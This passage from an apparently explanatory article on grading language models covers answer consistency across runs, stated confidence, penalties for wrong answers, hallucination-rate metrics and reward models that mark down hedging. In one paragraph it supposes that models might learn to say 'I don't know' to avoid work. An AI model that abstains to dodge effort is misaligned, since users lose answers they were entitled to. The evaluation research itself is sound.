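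If a model is 70% confident in answer A and sometimes answers B instead, making it always answer A is an improvement only if it still states its 70% confidence. Otherwise, people who compare its runs can't see that B is a real possibility.

Pass@4 has the opposite fault. It ranks the alternating model first, because four varied guesses are more likely to include the right answer. It doesn't even reward varying answers in proportion to belief, since a model scores highest here by answering A on only 57% of runs, which gives it a 94% chance of being right at least once.

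A sensible rule for graders is to ask for the same final answer on every run and look for uncertainty in the stated confidence. A model that answers "A, 70%" every time fully satisfies this rule. One that answers "probably A" also satisfies it, though it states its confidence less precisely. A grader should treat "A, 70%", "probably A" and "A" as the same final answer.

The stated confidence should also be stable, since the evidence doesn't change between runs. A proper score already penalises instability here. If a model's reports *q* vary from run to run and the true probability is *p*, its expected Brier loss is

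$$p(1-p) + (\bar q - p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average report. A model that alternates between "50% A" and "90% A" is correct on average, but the variance of 0.04 raises its loss from 0.21 to 0.25. The evaluator doesn't need a separate penalty for this kind of variation.

Graders should be somewhat lenient when two answers are nearly tied. If A has a 51% chance of being right and B has 49%, a model that draws its answer from those probabilities is right 50% of the time instead of 51%, so switching between answers does users almost no harm. Its chance of being right on all four of four tries (pass^4) is about 6%, against 51% for a model that always answers A. A grader who relies on pass^4 would treat this as a serious defect, even though a user learns the same thing from "A, 51%" as from "B, 49%".

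The rule doesn't cover requests for variety. Someone who asks for a story idea five times probably wants five different ideas, and a model that simulates die rolls should not give the same number every time.

### What agreement can and cannot show

When a question has a single right answer, disagreement between runs proves that some of them are wrong. If the most common answer appears in 60% of runs, at most 60% of the runs can be right, and an evaluator can work this out without knowing the right answer. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because every run can repeat the same mistake.

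Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, measured how often that happens. They put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, asking for a short answer and a stated confidence. They then had each model answer every question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the original. After they removed one disputed question and corrected the marking, DeepSeek had nine wrong answers and Sonnet had eight. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three new answers, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. The repeated errors included naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance.

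Nine errors are too few to give a precise rate, since four out of nine is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Still, unanimous wrong answers were clearly not rare in this test.

Agreement did provide some evidence that an answer was correct. The Brier score that Meyer and colleagues report for DeepSeek's agreement implies that 4% to 5% of its unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 9% of all its answers. But someone who accepted every unanimous answer would still have accepted nearly half of the model's mistakes.

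Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among three samples did. Meyer and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Stated confidence scored 96% for DeepSeek and 94% for Sonnet, while agreement scored 77% and 79%. Agreement among three samples has only four possible values, so it produces many ties. More samples would probably narrow the gap, but they can't remove a mistake that the samples share. Averaging the two signals brought no statistically reliable benefit for either model.

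A model's stated confidence also varies with how one asks for it. The researchers kept each answer fixed and asked about its correctness in different words, once by asking for the probability that it was wrong. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold because of the wording alone. A product that shows users only answers rated above 80% would have shown or hidden those answers depending on how its developer phrased the question.

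Marking errors can distort all of these comparisons. Automatic matching put the models' accuracy at 86% and 88%, and checking by hand raised it to 91% and 92%. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but a model had correctly answered eight. When the key is wrong, a model that is sure of the right answer looks overconfident, and one that repeats it on every run looks consistently wrong.

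### How much wording alone can change

Repeating an identical prompt doesn't show how a model's answers vary with wording. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) isolated this variation by testing small open models at temperature 0 to remove random sampling. They gave each model 500 examples from each of five benchmarks and presented every example in five ways. One version put the instruction before the text instead of next to the request for an answer, another added three worked examples, and another asked for step-by-step reasoning.

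When the task was to classify a short text, moving the instruction lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of five models and two benchmarks, by between 6 and 47 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest drop, from 75% to 28% at sorting news items by topic. On two benchmarks of harder multiple-choice questions, the same change moved accuracy by no more than about 6 points in either direction.

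Larger models weren't always less affected by wording. On a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) varied by 8 points between its best and worst wording, while Mistral-7B (7.2 billion) varied by 50. All the models in the audit had fewer than eight billion parameters, so it can't show how much wording affects the leading models.

Stated confidence was far too high on the hardest benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The five main models got 16% to 29% right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they gave to their answer tokens. The models were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, and the size of the gap changed by less than 10 points for four of the five. Stated confidence can therefore be poorly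 calibrated even if it hardly changes with wording. On the easier benchmarks, the calibration error of stated confidence was usually close to or below that of the token probabilities.

The models sometimes gave no usable number. With one wording of the sentence test, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence on only 0.2% of examples, although it usually gave one with other wordings. An evaluator who averaged over all wordings would have missed this and calculated calibration from only the readable replies.

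Karmakar and Chatterjee also found a fault in their own marking. Their program looked for the answer's letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning on a set of science questions, the letter often appeared in the middle of a sentence, and the five models' average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised it to 76%, so the marking program had caused nearly all of the apparent inconsistency.

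A grader should penalise a model when the substance of its answer changes because the question was worded differently. But the evaluator has to read some of the replies first, or the grader may penalise the model for just phrasing a right answer differently.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A grader needs to group free-text answers by meaning before measuring how much they differ. Suppose ten runs give a deadline as "1 March" three times, "March 1" three times, "the first of March" twice and "1 April" twice. The four wordings express only two answers, 1 March in 80% of runs and 1 April in 20%.

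Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, builds this grouping into the measurement. The evaluator sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group *c*. The result is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread over more meanings. In the deadline example it is 0.50. Calculated from the wordings instead, the entropy would be 1.37, and most of that would reflect style. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which here is 1.6 by meaning and 3.9 by wording.

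Grouping takes judgement, and a model that does the grouping can make mistakes. "About 1,200" and "1,204" may be the same answer for a tourist but not for an accountant. "A" and "probably A" belong in one group because they name the same answer, but merging them discards the hedge, so the evaluator should record each reply's confidence first.

Small samples tend to understate the spread of a model's answers. If a model gives A on 70% of runs and B on 30%, four runs will all give the same answer about 25% of the time, and the measured semantic entropy will be zero. With ten runs, this happens about 3% of the time. Even a perfectly measured entropy of zero shows only that the model is consistent. The unanimous errors Meyer and colleagues found would all have had a semantic entropy of zero across the three further samples.

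### A procedure for grading repeated answers

1. Before looking at any model's answers, classify each question as settled or uncertain. A question is settled if the prompt, or a source that the model can consult, determines the answer. Forecasts, ambiguous requests and questions with incomplete evidence are uncertain. So are obscure facts that the model may never have learned and can't look up. Disagreement between models is a poor basis for classifying, since it would excuse exactly the slips that Humanity's First Exam tries to catch.

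2. Ask each question at least ten times, at the settings that users will get, and repeat this with several wordings. Request a final answer and a probability that it is right. Keep the full replies and their dates, so that a later reviewer can mark them again.

3. Record the stated confidence, then group the final answers by meaning. Check a sample of the groups by hand, along with every answer that the marking program calls wrong if there are few enough. Put abstentions in a group of their own, because scoring them raises separate questions.

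4. Compare spread with error. Numerical answers allow the weather forecasters' test, in which the ensemble's variance predicts its squared error. For other answers, sort the questions by the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and check how often that answer was right. If answers with a 70% share are right 70% of the time, the spread is justified. Look separately at the questions where all runs agreed, since shared mistakes collect there.

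5. Report accuracy, consistency and calibration separately for settled and uncertain questions. For settled questions, pass^k is a good measure of consistency. For uncertain ones, report how often the final answer changed and how likely the model thought the alternatives were, so that readers can tell a near tie from an erratic answer. Give the Brier score alongside the calibration error.

A model that follows the rule about stable answers will look overconfident in step 4, because it gives the same answer, such as "A, 70%", on every run but is wrong on 30% of such questions. The evaluator can ignore this lack of variation if the model's stated probabilities are well calibrated. If the model states no probabilities, variation between runs may be the only sign of its doubt, so a developer should get the model to express doubt in words or numbers before training that variation away.

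## Grading guesses and "I don't know"

An evaluator who counts a model's abstentions separately still has to decide how many marks they earn. Most tests give "I don't know" no marks, the same as a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* marks on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it scores best by answering whenever *p* is above zero.

Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 1,000 people the model knows nothing about. A model that picks dates at random will get about three right and state about 997 false birthdays. It will still rank above a model that says "I don't know" every time.

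### How common tests reward guessing

AI researchers call plausible, confidently stated falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that they persist partly because of how evaluators mark tests. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, after a preprint in September 2025, and three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best policy on a right-or-wrong test, even for a model that is unsure which answer the grader will accept, because at least one answer must have some chance of earning the mark and "I don't know" has none.

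Models have plenty to guess about. Some facts appear only once in the training text, such as a birthday given in a single obituary, and a model can't work them out from patterns. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper shows that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training. Later training can teach it to decline such questions. But a model that declines often loses a few lucky guesses, so a developer who chooses between versions by accuracy may discard the more careful one.

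The researchers examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards in mid-2025, and nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine included the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields. In the tenth, WildBench, language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by making something up than by saying "I don't know". Ten prominent tests can't show how common it is overall to give no credit for "I don't know", and some less prominent tests count it as the right answer to certain questions.

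The effect on rankings can be large. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. They asked the questions once without extra instructions and once with a note that only right answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
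|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instructions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes more than three times as many errors. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher accuracy. Its accuracy was lower on the first run because it declined to guess, so ranking the models by accuracy made its caution look like a lack of knowledge.

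### Stating the penalty in the question

The usual remedy is to take marks off for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model that answers with confidence *p* can expect

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Penalty *L* | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected marks at 70% confidence | Expected marks at 95% confidence |
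|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | 0.50 |

Giving credit for abstentions has the same effect as penalising errors. If a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), subtracting *t* from every mark and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for an error. A test that gives 75% credit for "I don't know" therefore has the same threshold as one that takes off three marks per error.

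Penalties for errors are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. Students guess more in an exam than they would at work, because they know how the examiner will mark them. A language model that has to infer the marking scheme may leave questions unanswered on a test that doesn't penalize errors, as GPT-5-mini did, or guess on one that does.

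A penalty score is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, because it shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below one threshold. With *L* = 3, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and both get the same score if they are right. An evaluator can learn more by repeating the test with several penalties, and can later average over thresholds to build a training reward.

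### The SimpleQA experiment

Stated penalties are useful only if they favour more careful models. To test this, Kalai and colleagues compared each of four models with a more cautious version of itself. The cautious version answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it says "I don't know". Agreement between the answers is an imperfect sign of knowledge, but the method is simple and needs no retraining.

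In the table, the first number in each cell is for the ordinary model and the second is for the cautious version. The last column shows the average mark when one mark is deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, no instructions | Accuracy, stated *L* = 0 | Score, stated *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
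| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without instructions, the cautious version of every model had lower accuracy, and GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, even though it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%. With a stated penalty of one mark, the cautious version of GPT-5 scored 0.30, compared with 0.18 without the method, and the cautious versions of the other three models also did better.

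Abstaining can't raise the score at *L* = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, so the researchers replaced the agreement check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points at this setting come from having a second try, and they don't show that caution improves scores on an ordinary accuracy test.

A penalty can favour caution even when the models don't know about it. When the researchers applied a one-mark penalty without telling the models, the cautious version of GPT-5 still scored far better than the ordinary one (0.28 against 0.05). Stating the penalty mainly let the ordinary models adjust. With only a few words changed in the prompt, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 also adjusted in the other direction, going from 37% to 46% right when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty.

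The models abstained more as the penalty rose, in all cases but one, but they remained overconfident and still answered too often at higher penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four ordinary models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when it was more than 75% sure. The cautious versions did better at these penalties too.

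Marking errors distort scores more when the penalty for wrong answers is high. At *L* = 9, if the answer key is wrong or the grader misreads a reply, a right answer loses 9 marks instead of earning 1, a difference of 10. If the grader wrongly rejects about 5% of answers, as happened to one model in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the average score falls by half a mark per question. An evaluator should therefore check the key carefully before concluding from such a test that a model is overconfident.

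### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Some benchmarks already penalise errors. One of the most widely quoted is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Its main score runs from −100 to 100 and is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero, so this is the penalty score with *L* = 1, and answering raises the expected score when confidence exceeds 50%.

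At the launch in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models reached their scores by guessing less, while OpenAI's and xAI's did so mostly by answering more questions correctly.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a right answer:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}.$$

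In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was four points higher. Those figures come from the original set of questions, which the firm replaced in October with version 1.1, a set of only 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published. It also corrected some questions and added new ones. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

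The newer version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate at the start of November 2026, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

Gemini 4 Argon isn't among the top three on net score despite its very low rate of 4%. Its net score is at most 46, so at that rate it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

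### How the rate can mislead

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined. It leaves out every question the model got right, so people may misread a rate of 60% as meaning that 60% of the model's answers are false. Suppose one model gets 90 questions right and 6 wrong and declines 4. Its rate is 6/10, or 60%. Another model that gets 40 right and 12 wrong and declines 48 makes twice as many errors, but its rate is only 12/60, or 20%.

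The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the first model learns the answer to one of the questions it used to decline, it has 91 right, 6 wrong and 3 declined. It still gets 6 wrong, but its rate rises from 60% to 67%. The firm's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so learning the answer lowers the model's total from these two parts from 11.0 to 10.8 points. The second model doesn't have this problem, because it gets wrong or declines so many questions that one more right answer barely changes its rate.

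A model can have a high hallucination rate without guessing too much. Suppose a model is calibrated and 70% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. Under the benchmark's own main score, it should answer all of them, which earns a net score of 40. Because it never declines, every question it misses is a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate is 100%. If it declined every question, its hallucination rate would be 0%, but its net score would also be 0.

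The rate is useful because it describes what a model does at the limits of its knowledge. Adding easy questions that every model gets right would raise accuracy but leave the rate unchanged. But a reader needs the counts of right, wrong and declined answers to interpret the rate.

Readers can estimate those counts from the published figures. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of questions and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and rate imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on just under 5%. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice for someone who can easily spot a false answer, and Gemini 4 Carbon for someone who can't. If the models behaved the same way at every penalty, their scores would be equal when a wrong answer loses about half as many points as a right one earns.

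### A score for probability spread over several answers

Counts of right, wrong and declined answers ignore how a model divides its probability among the options. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that takes this into account. In a multiple-choice test with "I don't know" as an extra option, let $p_c$ be the probability the model gives to the correct answer, $P_W$ the total for the wrong answers and $p_{\text{idk}}$ the probability for "I don't know". The distributional correctness score, in its default form, is

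$$\text{DCS} = (p_c - P_W)(1 - p_{\text{idk}}).$$

The score is 1 for certainty in the right answer, −1 for certainty in a wrong one and 0 for complete abstention. Burns compares two models that both assign 40% probability to the right answer. One puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Both would get the same result under plain accuracy because both rank the right answer first.

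Crediting the second model for its doubt sounds like what a proper score should do, but this score is not proper. Suppose the evidence gives A a 70% chance and B 30%. The expected scores for different reports are:

| Report | Expected DCS |
|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.16 |
| 50% A, 50% "I don't know" | 0.10 |
| 100% A | 0.40 |
| 100% "I don't know" | 0 |

Claiming certainty earns more than twice as much as the honest report. The same thing happens with any beliefs. For a fixed share *r* on "I don't know", moving probability from a less likely answer to the likeliest one always raises the expected score. If the likeliest answer has a chance *b* of being right and gets all the remaining probability, the expected score is

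$$(2b-1)(1-r)^2.$$

This is highest at *r* = 0 when *b* is above 50%, so the best report is complete certainty. Below 50%, the best report is complete abstention, so the score never favours an honest spread. If the model puts no probability on "I don't know", the formula reduces to $2p_c - 1$, a rescaled version of the linear score, which rewards exaggeration.

Burns also allows different weights for right and wrong answers. If wrong answers weigh *L* times as much as right ones, the threshold becomes *L*/(1 + *L*), the same as under the simpler rule with a stated penalty of *L* for an error. A model that maximised either score would therefore behave the same way.

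Burns says the score is intentionally not proper. Burns argues that a factual question, unlike a weather forecast, already has a definite answer, so it makes no sense to ask a model how often each option is correct. But a model that doesn't know the answer can still be right on 70% of the questions where it states 70% confidence, and users can act on that.

Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks, and all six had negative scores on half of the benchmarks. The best average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 0.678. Burns takes these results as a sign of systematic overconfidence, but the low scores are partly due to how the score is calculated. A model that divides its probability evenly among four options, the least confident forecast possible, scores −0.5. The score can help describe how a model distributes its probability, but using it as a training reward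 would teach the model to state certainty.

### Objections to penalties and thresholds

Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot a question says how much a mistake would matter. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that tests without stated penalties are closer to real use. A test with stated penalties still measures whether a model can adjust its caution at all, which it must be able to do before it can judge the stakes for itself. Companies that build products on a model can also state the penalty once, in the instructions sent with every request.

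The context often shows how much harm a wrong answer could do. Making up an acronym's expansion usually does little harm, but making up a lift's weight limit could get someone injured. An evaluator could ask both kinds of question without stating a penalty and check whether the model declines more often when errors are dangerous, although people may disagree about how bad each error is. Because the SimpleQA experiment changed only the prompts, it can't show whether training with stated penalties would make a model more careful when none is stated.

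Any single penalty will also be wrong for most uses. A confidence threshold of 50%, for example, is too low for drug doses and too high for a pub quiz. It helps to report results at several penalties and to publish the counts of right, wrong and declined answers so that readers can apply their own. Evaluators can avoid a separate run for each penalty by asking for an answer and a stated confidence, then applying the thresholds afterwards. "A, 70%" then counts as an answer at *L* = 1 and as an abstention at *L* = 3. This tests the model's stated confidence rather than its decisions, so an evaluator who cares about when a model declines still needs to run the test with the penalty in the prompt.

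Models might also learn to say "I don't know" to avoid work. A penalty score partly discourages this. With *L* = 3, a model that declines a question it had a 95% chance of answering correctly scores 0.80 marks less on average than if it had answered. But the deterrent is weak when effort brings only a small gain. If an hour of searching would raise a model's chance of being right to 55%, answering would earn an average of just 0.10 marks at *L* = 1, and even a small deduction for long responses would make giving up the better policy.

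An evaluator can check for needless abstentions by asking the declined questions again, with no penalty for wrong answers, and counting how many the model gets right. The figures for GPT-5-mini allow a rough version of this check. When researchers asked it to guess, it answered about 62% more of the questions, but only about 9% of those extra answers were right. Declining them was the better choice for any penalty above a tenth of a mark per wrong answer, so there is little sign that the model abstained needlessly.

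Burns's results may show the opposite case. Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly 0% accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have ranked "I don't know" first almost every time. Burns attributes the zero to the model failing to follow the format. Whatever the cause, the model's distributional correctness score was slightly positive, at 0.014, so a score above zero doesn't guarantee that a model is useful.

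Hedged answers such as "I'd guess A, but I'm not sure" are harder to grade because they are neither flat answers nor abstentions. If the grader counts this one as an answer, the model gets no credit for the hedge when A is false. If the grader counts it as an abstention, the model gets no credit for being right when A is true. Either way, training on these marks gives the model no reason to hedge, even when a hedged answer would be most useful to a reader. AA-Omniscience has a fourth category for partly right answers, but it covers an answer's content, not how sure it sounds. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple and would like to see tests that handle phrases such as "I would guess".

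Asking for a percentage with every answer avoids the problem, but the percentages can't replace a count of errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives only false answers and attaches 0% confidence to each. Many users, especially those who ignore warnings, would be better off without those answers. An evaluator should therefore grade the answer and the confidence separately instead of forcing "probably A" into one of the three categories.

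## Testing whether a reward model or judge marks down hedging

Penalizing wrong answers requires an answer key, which most chatbot requests don't have. Developers then rely on a reward model or an AI judge, a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. Before training on the grader's scores, developers should test whether it prefers confident wording for its own sake.

### How a preference for confidence gets in

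Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's text output with a single score, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) explains. They train it on pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person or another AI has chosen the better one. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss for a pair as

$$-\ln \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

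where *R* is the score. The loss depends on which answer won, not on why. Suppose annotators see pairs that differ only in wording and choose the direct version over the hedged one 55% of the time. The average loss is then lowest when the direct version scores ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, higher. A slight preference among annotators becomes a standing bonus for direct wording, which wrong answers can earn too.

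Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a preference against hedging in the training data for an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so annotators seem to have disliked hedging rather than preferred confidence. They may also have missed many errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), factual errors affected annotators' overall ratings much less than some other faults did.

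The reward model's preference was much stronger. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies that contained an opening phrase but no answer. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

### What people do with confident wording

People act on these phrases. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs, which were English with French, German or Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. On average, they relied on strongly confident openings 65% of the time, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

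The researchers multiplied these rates by how often models' strongly worded answers were wrong on a separate multiple-choice test. For GPT-4o, this gave a 7% chance in English and a 12% chance in Japanese that someone would rely on a wrong, strongly worded answer. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 25% and 55%. The calculation assumes that people trust wrong answers as readily as right ones, which the experiment couldn't test because participants never saw the answers.

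An earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues did show answers and gave feedback over 50 rounds, with about 25 people in each condition. When wording matched correctness throughout, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another condition, five answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong but sounded confident, and participants made the right choice in only 86% of the rounds where wording matched correctness. When those five answers were instead right but hedged, the figure was 98%, so confident wrong answers did more lasting harm than hedged right ones in this small experiment.

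### Evidence on AI judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds confident or hedged phrases to answers without changing their content. In one test, judges were given a reference answer and had to decide only whether another answer was correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording, 91.2% with confident phrases and 73.7% with hedges. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8% when the answers were hedged, while GPT-4-turbo's did not drop. Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sound close to a refusal, which may explain part of the effect.

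Human judges with the same reference answers were correct about 87% of the time, regardless of wording. They judged only 100 answers, but the contrast with the preference data suggests that people rely on wording mainly when they can't check the content.

A bias against hedging can reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, it won only 22.8%.

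These judges are now old, but a newer test found the same preference. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), every language model tested as a grader of job interviews gave hedged answers lower marks than confident ones. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. Three attempts to remove the bias helped some models, but others kept it or became more biased.

### What an ideal judge would prefer

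If a judge knows an answer is right, it should prefer the direct version, because the hedge gives readers a needless reason to doubt it. If it knows the answer is wrong, it should prefer the hedged version. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks direct right answers best, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

The Brier score gives the same order if the hedge conveys more than 50% confidence. Suppose "the answer is 12" conveys 95% confidence and "I think it's 12" conveys 60%. If 12 is right, the loss is 0.0025 for the plain answer and 0.16 for the hedged one. If 12 is wrong, the loss is 0.90 for the plain answer and 0.36 for the hedged one. If the hedge conveys only 40%, a hedged wrong answer has a lower loss than a hedged right one, so the judge needs a separate mark for correctness to keep the order.

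A judge that can't tell whether the answer is right should apply a proper score to the stated probability. If it estimates that the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected Brier loss is lower for whichever version states a probability closer to *p*. In this example, it should prefer the hedged 60% to the confident 95% whenever *p* is below their midpoint, 77.5%. Using this score as a training reward is risky when the judge has less information than the model. A judge with no information would favor "50%" even from a model that is correctly 95% sure. It is safer to wait for the outcome or to train on questions with checkable answers.

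Some developers already write this order into their instructions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) has an AI annotator rate honesty from 1 to 5, with 1 for "confidently incorrect", 2 for unsure and entirely wrong, and 3 for "I don't know". A similar prompt in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) puts precisely expressed uncertainty in the same category as being correct and confident. Such instructions can work only to the extent that the annotator can tell which answers are right.

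### The matched-answer test

An evaluator can compare a grader with this ideal by changing the wording of an answer and nothing else.

1. Choose questions with well-checked answers, and find a plausible wrong answer to each. With 500 questions, a measured share near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

2. Write the right and the wrong answer in three versions each: plain ("The answer is 12"), hedged ("I'm not sure, but I think the answer is 12") and confident at the same length ("I have checked, and I know the answer is 12"). The third version shows whether the grader dislikes doubt or any added opening. In the OpenAssistant scores, more than half of the drop from plain to hedged wording also occurred with confident wording.

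3. Keep the formatting identical. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges strongly preferred text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content.

4. Get a score for every version. If the judge compares two answers side by side, run each comparison in both orders.

5. Count how often the hedged version beats the confident one, separately for right and wrong answers. An ideal judge prefers the hedge for 0% of right answers and 100% of wrong ones. A judge that always prefers hedges also reaches 100% on wrong answers, so the evaluator needs both figures. Count too how often a hedged right answer beats a confident wrong one, which should be always.

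6. Report separately the questions where the grader scores the plain wrong answer above the plain right one. There, preferring a hedge on the right answer is consistent with the grader's own mistaken view.

7. Repeat the test with other hedges, since one phrase may have an unusual effect.

### The March 2026 study of reward models

Fein and colleagues ran a version of this test on five reward models, four recent (three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI) and one older (OpenAssistant). They took questions from GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU, PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks). They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", so they didn't hold length fixed.

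They then removed the models' internal signal for hedging. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, the vector *h*, and computes the score from it. The researchers averaged this vector over hedged examples and over direct ones, and scaled the difference between the two averages to length one. This gave a "hedging direction" *p*. For every new answer, they subtracted the part of *h* that lies along *p*:

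$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This needs no retraining. The table shows results on the mathematics set before and after the change. An ideal judge would score 100% in every column. The last column covers only questions where the model already ranked the direct right answer above the wrong one.

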